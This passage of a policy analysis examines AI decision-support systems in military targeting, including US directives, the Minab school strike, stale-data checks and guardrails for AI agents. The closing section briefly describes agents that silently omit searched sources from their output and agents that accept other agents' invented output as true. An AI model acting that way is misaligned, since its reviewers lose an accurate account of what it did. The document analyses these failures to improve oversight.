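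Blanchard and Bruun argue that if an officer approves everything an AI-DSS recommends, the system becomes in practice an autonomous weapon that a person oversees only in name. They point to the American Patriot missile system, which has manual and automatic modes, so a setting determines whether the same equipment is a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. Habsora, the Israeli system also known as Gospel, leaves formal authority for each strike with a person, but Israeli forces have reportedly organized the work so that little happens between a recommendation and an attack. The law sets no minimum review time or rejection rate, so a lawyer who wanted to show that approval had become nominal would have to argue from the circumstances, such as how long officers took and what they opened on the screen.

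Responsibility for legal decisions rests with states and individual people, and they cannot hand it to a machine. But the responsible person can be hard to identify. For Site 114, one person wrote the database entry three years ago, another chose the detection threshold, a third set the weights, and a language model wrote "probable" on the card. Blanchard and Bruun call this the problem of many hands, and opaque software makes it worse. An investigator can work out who was responsible only if somebody logged each of those choices, so record-keeping has a legal purpose as well as a technical one.

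Article 36 of the same protocol obliges states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them. It is unclear whether this obligation covers an AI-DSS. The ICRC argues that it does when the software is built into a weapon platform or influences how forces use their weapons. The Maven Smart System would probably qualify on that view, but states have not worked through the question. It is also unclear how often a system would need to be reviewed, since a review of Maven running on Claude might not cover Maven running on ChatGPT and Grok.

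### Directive 3000.09 and the software it leaves out

The main American rule on machines and the use of force is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. Its central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Small Wars Journal (2026), that requirement has long caused friction between officials who want to buy weapons quickly and those who review them on legal and ethical grounds. The word "appropriate" sets no fixed amount, so a crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile and a staff planning next week's raid may both comply, even though the crew can exercise much less judgement.

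The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons systems sets conditions on the use and development of these weapons but, contrary to a common belief, does not ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the current version came out. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* adds that senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless one of several exemptions applies.

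All of this depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Maven does not meet this definition because a person approves each fire order.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways regard this as a serious gap. They argue that the directive covers weapons but leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Such software narrows the choices before a person gives the final order, and under time pressure the person can't easily verify what it recommends. In their view, officials have paid it little attention because they presume that it preserves human judgement as long as a person gives that order. In the case of Site 114, the directive doesn't cover how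 the software chose the 50 objects on the officer's screen.

The gap is a little narrower than the memo suggests. The directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons includes weapon systems whose software identifies or prioritizes possible targets for the operator, provided that the operator still selects the target. The directive therefore covers an aiming computer that highlights vehicles for a gun crew, but arguably not a headquarters platform that does the same for a whole corps, because nobody classes the platform as a weapon system. This is odd because the headquarters platform influences far more attacks. Reclassifying Maven as part of a semi-autonomous weapon would require its users to exercise appropriate care, but it would not require senior Pentagon officials to review the system, because weapons that are only semi-autonomous are exempt from that review.

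CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes redefining an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software that directs other machines, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that the existing test depends on what the human does, not on what the system is made of, so there is no good reason to apply it only to drones and missiles. The change is sensible for a future in which software runs a whole attack, but it would not affect the present case, because Maven with a person approving each strike would still not count as an autonomous weapon.

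Rosen and Anderson-Samways would go further and write human oversight of AI-DSS into the directive. They want a named individual in the chain of command to be accountable for every engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. The Pentagon would have to keep logs and readable traces of the software's reasoning and conduct legal reviews of AI-DSS as a means or method of warfare.

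Naming one accountable officer is easy and would help with the problem of many hands, but it could be unfair if she must answer for weights and thresholds she cannot inspect. Requiring careful review at every stage is harder to carry out because "careful", like "appropriate", has no fixed meaning. A rule about targets on the list would still not cover the 1,850 objects that never reached the screen. The legal review may be the most useful of the four because it would happen before the software is in use, when somebody can still change the weights.

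Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* takes the more conservative position that the directive needs only tighter definitions. Officials and commentators routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised ones and the newer idea of "agentic warfare", and the article warns that this can lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy these systems. The complaint is fair, but precise weapon definitions alone will not settle what the reviewer of a target list has to do.

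The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version seems to be public as of early October, so an overseer has to work from the 2023 text, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) also listed as the latest in March. Small Wars Journal speculated that the update might relax the thresholds for some non-lethal or lower-risk systems. The memorandum refers to adopting "AI systems" that respect the chain of command, which is broad enough to let the Pentagon bring AI-DSS under the directive if it chooses.

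### Faster adoption, and what Congress has added

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI memorandum of 9 January 2026 changed the conditions in which people apply the directive, without amending it. He told the department to adopt commercial AI models soon after their public release and to remove internal rules that slow their adoption. One of the projects he launched is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. He also ordered officials to add a standard clause permitting "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services within 180 days. As a result, reviewers work with software that changes more often, and they can no longer rely on the supplier's own restrictions as a second safeguard.

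NSPM-11 extends the same approach to the intelligence agencies. An overseer can use its requirement that AI systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A reviewer could reasonably ask how anyone can monitor the outcomes of a ranking when nobody records what the software left off the list. The memorandum also keeps commanders responsible at every level. According to the summary accompanying Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, accountability for AI use sits within the military chain of command, with no role for an outside regulator.

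NSPM-11 also rescinded a Biden administration memorandum, NSM-25, and its attached guidance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy group EPIC objects that the old text emphasized civil liberties and human rights, whereas the new one tells agencies to respect them without much explanation of how. EPIC's complaint is mostly about surveillance, but it applies to targeting too, because a general duty to follow the law gives a reviewer little help with a particular target list. More detailed rules may exist by now, since NSPM-11 ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days.

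Congress has mainly dealt with testing. Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to oversee AI models and develop a standard framework for assessing them. This could eventually give reviewers the error rates they now lack, but the section places no duty on the person who reads a recommendation. The act for 2027 was not final in early October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Section 917 of the Senate committee's version would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems and does not concern AI-DSS.

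### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also set limits by contract. Anthropic let the armed forces use Claude for a wide range of work, including in Maven, but refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models are not reliable enough to run weapons without people, and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon answered that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose. Officials said that laws and the Pentagon's own policies already govern those uses, and that a private company should not decide what the military may do.

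The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk after it refused. NSPM-11 then made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American personnel depend on. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate that policy. An appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline in C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

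The Pentagon has reason to worry about dependence, because a unit that plans its attacks with a supplier's model would be in danger if the supplier could withdraw it mid-operation. CSIS makes a similar case for government ownership of such software, to protect it from the decisions of chief executives. But "any lawful use" is a clear standard only where the law is clear, and states have not settled how far an officer may rely on a machine's target list. The clause therefore permits a great deal without anyone having decided that it should.

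This dispute changed very little for AI-DSS, although people often discuss it as if it were about human control of AI in war generally. A person approves the strike on Site 114, so the system that proposed it is not a fully autonomous weapon, and neither of Anthropic's exceptions would have applied. Claude was part of Maven throughout the dispute. A supplier that wanted to limit decision support would need a different kind of clause, perhaps one requiring that users can see the sources behind each summary.

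### International texts

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding, but it covers military AI in general and therefore AI decision support systems. The declaration says states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand what a system can and cannot do, make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of automation bias.

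That clause is the closest thing to an international rule on the officer who clicks "accept, accept, accept", but it covers only training. A state could train her well, give her 300 recommendations to review in one shift and still comply.

The longest-running international talks take place in a UN group of governmental experts set up in 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus on a draft called the rolling text, and its current mandate leads up to a review conference in November 2026. The draft covers only systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, the same limit as in the Pentagon's directive. Some of its measures would still suit AI-DSS, and Blanchard and Bruun single out responsible chains of command, audit trails and procedures for investigating harmful incidents.

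They set out three ways for states to deal with AI-DSS:

- States could add AI-DSS to the talks on autonomous weapons. Diplomats there have spent a decade on how people and machines share targeting decisions. But the group avoids discussing particular technologies, AI included, and it would have to pick out the few AI-DSS that most resemble weapons or else take on a subject too large to treat in any detail.
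- A separate process for AI-DSS could draw on experience from medicine and policing, where people also act on machine advice. It would need money, new expertise and years of argument about its scope, and its rules might contradict those for autonomous weapons where the two kinds of system overlap.
- States could leave AI-DSS to general discussions of military AI. This keeps things flexible, and the results would probably be too vague to reduce specific risks.

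Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a dedicated process, though they accept that any of the three options is defensible. A dedicated process looks like the best fit for the subject. But the experts on autonomous weapons have been meeting for ten years and still have only a draft, so people arranging oversight now should not wait for an international rule.

### What to settle before using a system

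*AI for Military Decision-Making*, which Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner and two colleagues published at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2025, is more practical. It gives commanders non-binding advice on using AI decision support systems and groups the considerations under scope, data and human-machine interaction. All three apply readily to the shed.

A tool's scope is the task its developers built and tested it for. The detector that marked the auger may be very good at counting vehicles in a tank park, but it was not built or tested to work out what kind of place a yard is. A tool can also end up outside its scope without any change to its code, for example when a headquarters that bought it to sort images starts using it to choose targets.

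Data includes both what the system learned from and what it receives in use. Problems with both contributed to what went wrong with Site 114, and a staff could have found them before the operation.

Human-machine interaction concerns what the user can understand and challenge, such as the weights behind a ranking, as well as her training and the time she has. Blanchard and Bruun also ask what the software connects to. Maven links directly to the artillery, so an analyst doesn't get the chance to notice an error that she would have when copying coordinates into another system by hand.

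These headings turn "feasible" and "appropriate" into questions a staff can answer in advance and write down. They don't set a limit on acceptable error. Using a detector that misses many objects can still be reasonable, provided someone with the authority to accept those misses did so knowingly.

In the table below, "silent" means the text places no specific duty on a person at that step. The Political Declaration's call for training applies to every row, so it has no column. The last column applies CSET's headings to each decision.

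| Decision | Law of armed conflict | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Question under CSET's headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting reports and images | Silent on what to read first | Silent | Scope: did anyone test the tool for this task? |
| Detecting objects and matching records | Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military; silent on who sets thresholds | Silent, unless the software is part of a weapon system | Data: do the training pictures resemble this area, and how old are the records? |
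| Ranking possible targets | Between targets of similar military value, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Silent, unless the software is part of a weapon system | Interaction: can the user see and question the weights? |
| Choosing a weapon and a course of action | Choose means and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm | Silent on planning software | Scope: has the tool faced problems like this one in tests? |
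| Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive | A person must judge; unsettled how far she may rely on a machine's estimate | Weapon users must follow the law of war; silent on estimates | Data: what does the estimate leave out? |
| Approving the strike | Whoever decides must have taken all feasible precautions; no minimum time for review | Appropriate human judgement and care, for weapons that the directive covers | Interaction: does the approver have the time and training to refuse? |
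| Calling off an attack | Cancel or suspend if the target proves civilian or the harm would be excessive | Appropriate care, for weapons that the directive covers | Interaction: will new information reach the approver in time? |

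## Checking the data behind a recommendation

A reviewer who has plenty of time, knows the law and understands the weights can still approve an attack on the wrong place because one record is out of date. On the card for Site 114, the entry about an armoured unit is three years old, but it takes up one line, just as an entry from last week would. Old and new entries look alike in a ranked list unless its designers make it show their age.

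Routine changes to a database can hide how old its information is. An entry has at least three dates: when somebody observed the place, when somebody entered the observation, and when a person or program last changed the entry. The computer records the date of the last change automatically, so that date is the most likely to survive. If a clerk corrects the spelling of the town's name, the entry for the shed gets today's date, although nobody has looked at the shed for three years. Merging entries has the same effect. When the software attached last night's radio emission to the old entry, the merged record looked as if someone had confirmed it last night.

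Suppose 3% of the buildings in a target database change use each year. The chance that an entry is still correct after n years is then 0.97^n, or about 99.9% for a week-old entry and 74% for a ten-year-old one. The 3% is invented, and a missile silo surely changes use less often than a shed. But at that rate, about 26 of every 100 ten-year-old entries would be wrong, and the reviewer could not tell from the list which ones.

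Aggregation can also make one observation look like several. Suppose the odds that the shed is military start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A report that is four times as likely if the shed is military as if it is not raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. Three such reports, from people who looked separately, would raise them to 64 to 4, or about 94%. If the second and third reports were copied from the first, the probability stays at 50%. The card lists three documents in either case, so the reviewer can tell the difference only by tracing each document back to the person who made the observation.

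### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

The evidence about how this happened is uneven. Anyone can examine the commercial satellite images, and a UN fact-finding mission has published its conclusions, which YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) sets out in some detail. Most of the rest comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation drew on more than two dozen current and former US officials. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school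 strike, report reveals* summarizes CNN's account of ignored warnings, which had three sources. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relays early findings from the New York Times.

| Date | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | A fence goes up between the base and the school | New York Times, via Gizmodo |
| By 2017 | Builders finish walls and separate entrances for the school | Commercial satellite images, via NDTV |
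| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings | Commercial satellite image, via NDTV |
| 2019 | US analysts note the changes in a system with no connection to the main targeting database | Anonymous officials, via NDTV |
| Before the strike | Staff ignore repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again | Three anonymous sources, via The New Arab |
| 28 February 2026 | Two missiles hit the school during the school day | UN mission, via YAC News |

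The main database still listed the site as an IRGC facility throughout these years. Investigators regard the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times.

The UN mission found seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor. Children moved to the upper floor, which the second missile struck shortly afterwards. Weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that flies to coordinates its operators choose. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base. This does not show that the people who chose the building knew it was a school.

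Reported death tolls range from just over 150 to 182. In a statement of 6 March, UN experts gave a reported figure of at least 165 schoolgirls (YubaNet, 2026). A few days later, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175 dead, as did the International Commission of Jurists (2026), a human rights organization of judges and lawyers. *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) gives a reported 168 people, including teachers and other staff, but Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170. The UN mission later gave a figure of at least 156, and Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) adds that about 120 of the dead were children. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

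The number 168 appears both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed, probably because one source misread another. The figures are also less independent than they look. In The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, Reuters attributes even the figures of more than 150 dead and around 120 schoolchildren to Iranian officials. The UN mission did interview 73 people, though for a report that covers much more than Minab, and its figure of at least 156 seems the safest minimum.

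### What investigators are said to have found

Within days of the strike, suspicion fell on the data. According to early findings relayed by Gizmodo, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had labelled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command. Investigators did not yet fully understand how the bad information had been passed along. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were also examining the work of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and studies satellite images of possible targets. It added that staff sometimes do not verify information in the opening days of a war.

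Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarizes several further failures that officials described to Bloomberg. The order for an overwhelming air assault had shortened the time for finalizing targets. The Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, which they expected to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

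A June New York Times report, cited by NDTV, adds that the officials choosing targets used seven-year-old satellite images that showed no school. This is hard to reconcile with the timeline, because an image taken seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, two years after the walls were complete and a year after a commercial satellite had photographed the play markings. The "seven years" may be approximate, or the image may have been too coarse to show these features. The school may also have been visible, but not recognized by an analyst who had read "IRGC facility". In that case, newer imagery alone might not have prevented the strike.

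General Caine described months and sometimes years of planning for the first day's targets. That can be true even if time was short, because a site can be on file for years and still get a rushed final review. The reviewers may assume that someone has already examined the target properly because it is on file.

The accounts conflict more seriously over warnings about stale data. Officials told Bloomberg that people expected the software to warn them. CNN's sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform already had alerts to verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency". The two accounts may describe different programs or different groups of people, and the public reporting doesn't settle it. Designers of the oversight need to know which account is right. Adding an alert might help if there was none. But if busy people clicked past an existing alert,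 they would probably ignore a second one too, and the software should instead remove an unverified target from the list until somebody verifies it.

According to Bloomberg, Palantir said that other people are responsible for the data in the system and for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. This is a reasonable description of who owns the data. But if the officials Bloomberg cited are right, some users thought the software was checking for deficiencies, while Palantir thought that was someone else's job. A headquarters can avoid this misunderstanding with little effort by writing down who checks the age of each record, then testing that check with a record it knows is old.

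### How much of this was the software's fault?

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* states its sources' view in its title. It adds that military AI is currently designed mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound at Minab was a fixed site that the military had identified long before. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, discusses the strike alongside two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan: one on a medical facility in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and one on misidentified people in 2021, which killed 10.

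This is largely persuasive. The label was wrong years before anyone used Maven in a war with Iran, and staff working from a spreadsheet could have copied it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* likewise notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. However, Klare reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons in the campaign. The school's entry may well have passed through Maven, but no public account traces it from the database to the strike.

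Software also affects people's habits, which an argument about whether to blame people or software can miss. A staff officer who copies an entry from an old file by hand at least sees that the file is old. In Maven, the same entry appears beside fresh imagery and live feeds, and the officer may reasonably assume that a system with so much data has checked the entry against them.

Palantir built new tools after the attack came to light. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, they recheck the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This seems a sensible use of AI, because a program can check the 900th target as thoroughly as the first. Whether the tools would have caught the error at Minab depends on which data they can read. If they can read only the main targeting database, they will find an IRGC facility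 listed on the land of an IRGC compound, which is consistent. To find the problem, they would need access to the system holding the analysts' 2019 remarks, or to recent images or ordinary civilian records.

There seem to be no public figures on how many bad targets these tools catch or how many good ones they flag by mistake. Staff may also treat an unflagged target as verified, and officials quoted by Bloomberg say some staff already treated Maven's output that way. The screen should therefore list what the tool searched and what it could not reach. If it shows "No contradictions found in four of seven sources" instead of a green tick, the reviewer knows to check the other three.

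The cuts to civilian-protection staff are the hardest reported cause to assess. The Pentagon expanded civilian-protection work under an August 2022 plan, which put specialists in the commands and set up a centre to support them. These specialists study who lives and works around a possible target, help keep lists of places that forces must not strike, and question the assumptions in a target file. They are useful partly because an analyst who has spent a week building the case for a target is poorly suited to look for reasons to drop it.

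A full team might not have saved the school, because the wrong label also went uncorrected during the years when the Pentagon was building these teams up. The cuts therefore can't explain why the database was wrong. They might explain why nobody caught the error in the last weeks before the strike, when a specialist with the list of first-day targets and recent images could have checked the sites in towns one by one. An overseer who loses such staff should ask who now does that work. If it passes to the analysts who nominate the targets, the task is still formally assigned but loses most of its value.

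### The UN findings and the unpublished inquiry

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts, published its report on 17 September 2026. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and the report is not binding.

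Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". It concluded that the United States acted recklessly, meaning it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" purposefully attacked the school. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a person can act recklessly without wanting the result. They differ over whether the people involved knew they were taking a serious risk with an unverified record. The mission relied on interviews, images, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. This evidence can show how obvious the school was from outside, but it can't directly show what an officer in Central Command knew. If CNN's sources are right about the ignored warnings, that would support the mission's conclusion.

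The mission reported that credible civil society organizations thought the most likely cause was verification failures, including reliance on outdated intelligence. That agrees with what the anonymous officials said, but it isn't clear that it is independent evidence, since those organizations may have relied partly on the same press reports.

Reuters also reports that, according to the mission, the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not adequately verify it. If so, the file held a recent report as well as an old label, and the report would resemble the radio emission at Site 114. A report that a commander is at "the IRGC compound in Minab" does not establish which building he is in or whether that building still belongs to the compound. If it was attached to the old entry, it would have made the entry look current. Neither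 the mission's account as Reuters gives it nor the officials' accounts show that this happened.

The American inquiry remains unpublished. It began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. They sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to the CNN report in Egypt Independent. In June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the inquiry as in its final stages. An official told CNN that the delay since April came from the need to look further into failures that went back years. Yet by early July the Pentagon had still not asked the DIA, which had reportedly supplied the label, for its review.

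In mid-October the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, though the date was not final. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. The provision would have no effect while the Pentagon says the inquiry is incomplete. Even if the committee receives the report, the public may never see it.

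The UN mission's conclusions are official findings, and anyone can view the satellite images. The claims about old imagery, compressed preparation, staff cuts and reliance on Maven all rest on anonymous accounts. Those accounts are fairly consistent, but several may come from the same few officials.

### Checks before a target stays on the list

A headquarters can improve its own checks without waiting for the inquiry. It should start with those that take the least staff time, because software can do much of the checking on every target and people can then concentrate on the doubtful ones.

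The first thing to check is the date of last verification, which should be when a person last confirmed, from new evidence, what the place is used for. Editing the entry or copying it into another system must not reset this date. The date should appear beside the recommendation, so that the card for Site 114 reads "military use last observed three years ago" instead of "probable launcher". Somebody also has to set a maximum age for each kind of fact, perhaps an hour for a launcher's position and a year for the use of a building in a town. The Minab entry would have failed this check if its last real verification was as old as reports suggest. That would have been a warning, not proof of an error, since most old records are still right.

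The extra work is considerable but bounded. If 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets had exceeded the limit, and each new check took an hour, 30 analysts could have finished in one ten-hour shift. Ten hours is easy to find in months of planning but very hard to find when a list is drawn up overnight, so the check should begin when a site enters the database rather than when a commander asks for targets.

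The next step is to count the independent sources, meaning the people or sensors that observed the place, rather than the documents. In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because planners had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The targeting databases still placed the embassy at its former address, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. At Minab the label apparently went from the DIA to Central Command, and a reviewer who traced it back might have found that every mention of the IRGC rested on one old judgement. She would have learned that the case was weak, but not that the building was a school.

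A search for contradicting records could have told her that. The search has to start from the coordinates rather than the database entry, because records that disagree about what a place is often use different names for it. It also has to cover free-text remarks and civilian sources. For Site 114, that search finds the machinery dealer. At Minab, the 2019 remarks were in another system, and Semafor, citing Reuters, notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings found the school. The error would have been obvious to anyone with access to either source. If two systems cannot be connected, perhaps because they hold information at different classification levels, someone with access to both should run the search by hand. Otherwise the card should include a note that nobody has searched the second system.

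Armed forces also keep lists of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites, and software can compare every target's coordinates with them in seconds. A match should stop the process. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence, because a protected place may never have been added to the list. The public accounts do not show whether the Minab school was on such a list. If the list depended on the same database as the targeting label, the school was probably missing from it, and the check would not have flagged the school. Even a complete list can fail if it does not reach the people carrying out the attack. According to the US military's inquiry, the medical facility hit in 2015 was on the American no-strike list, but the aircrew had taken off without a copy. So the comparison should take place when a target is nominated and again shortly before the attack, using the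 current list.

Checking fresh imagery takes the most time, because a person has to look at it. The best method is probably to show a recent picture to an analyst who has not seen the label and ask her what the place is. Someone who has been told that a building is an IRGC facility can mistake a playground for a drill ground. The picture should postdate any plausible change of use, and one taken at midday on a weekday may show people whom a dawn picture misses. This check would very likely have caught the error at Minab. A Washington Post reporter pointed out that murals at the school had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years, and the UN experts considered the school clearly identifiable as a civilian object.

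Imagery shows little of what goes on inside a building, and an army can move into a school without changing its exterior. The UN mission found no evidence of military use at Minab, but elsewhere a picture of a playground would be a reason for further checks, not proof that the building was in civilian use.

Somebody must also decide who may waive a check, because waiting for one is sometimes worse than skipping it. If a launcher is about to fire from an open field, a commander may be right to skip the search for old records of the field. The case for a waiver is much weaker for a school building, which cannot move, on a list that staff had worked on for months. Only a named officer senior to the people under pressure to finish the list should be able to waive a check, and that officer should record the skipped check and the reason. Each waiver should cover one target and expire after a few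 hours, because a waiver for all targets older than a year would remove the check when it was most needed.

What happens to an unverified target by default matters as much as the rank of the officer responsible for it. Tired staff will let the target through if it stays on the list until somebody objects, but will delay the strike instead if it comes off the list until somebody signs for it. CNN's sources did not say who had the authority to set the warnings aside before the strike on Minab, or whether anyone had to sign.

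## Guardrails for agents that search, combine and rank data

A search by coordinates would have found the farm machinery dealer at Site 114, and an AI agent could run that search overnight for every site on a target list. Very few headquarters have enough staff to do this by hand. But an agent might also skip the business directory and return a neat page with no mention of it, so the reviewer would have no reason to ask whether it had been searched.

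An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a database search or an image archive, and writes the next step. Ordinary software carries out that step and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to write another step. This continues until the model produces an answer or something stops the loop. Some agents also start other agents for parts of the job and get back only their summaries.

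The software that put the shed on the list applied the same procedure to every site, so a tester could raise the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 and count the changes. An agent creates a new procedure for each question, and may query four databases for Site 114 but only two for the fuel depot. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, adds that agents can act differently even when their prompts look identical. A good test result is therefore only moderate evidence of how well an agent will perform in a later search.

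Suppose one agent searches for records, a second merges them, a third ranks the sites and a fourth writes the cards. The first drops the directory line because it lies 300 metres from the shed. The other three never receive that line, so asking the fourth to double-check its card would not help. Small error rates also compound. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, the whole chain is right about 82% of the time (0.98^10). Real chains may do better, because a later step sometimes exposes an earlier mistake, but the agencies also describe agents accepting other agents' invented output as true.

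### What the Pentagon is fielding

Most of the Pentagon's agents probably do office work. ExecutiveGov's *Google Adds Agent Designer to Gemini for Government* describes a tool on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, that lets staff build agents for unclassified work by describing the task in ordinary language. Staff use it for tasks such as drafting award submissions. The portal had recorded almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ExecutiveGov reports more than 100,000 custom agents, while Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, reports more than half a million. The higher figure may be more recent, or it may include agents that people built once and abandoned.

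*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the arrival of two more models on 31 August. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, wants to extend the portal, GenAI.mil, to higher classification levels. An agent that drafts award submissions will not endanger lives, but an intelligence security official told Washington Technology (*Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026) that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

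Agent Network is much closer to targeting. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company whose software coordinates agents, and the Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. Lisbeth Perez of MeriTalk dates the announcement to 25 June 2026 and reports that the first uses include predictive targeting. Officials want to offer agents through one common network so that each unit doesn't have to build its own. That should make the agents' activity easier to log, but a fault in a shared agent would affect several commands at once.

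The department stresses that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. The department also promises rigorous testing and oversight, but its announcement does not list the guardrails. A commander who receives three options within seconds still needs to know what the agents searched and what they discarded.

Vishal Sikka, a former senior executive at the software company SAP, doubts that agents can do such work reliably. As Washington Technology summarizes his argument, a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each word or part of a word it processes, so it will make things up when a task needs more computation than that. This is a good reason not to have a model work out a flight schedule without other software, but it is a weaker objection to an agent that passes the schedule to an ordinary planning program. It also has little bearing on Site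 114, where the problem was a missing record rather than a hard calculation.

Maven already includes most of the steps an agent would need. Klare describes commanders using it to generate lists of targets by category, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and automatically produce new output. CSIS reports that a user can also select a detected target and compare the weapons available against it without leaving the screen. If an agent ran these steps in sequence, a mistake in reading a damage report could affect the next target list.

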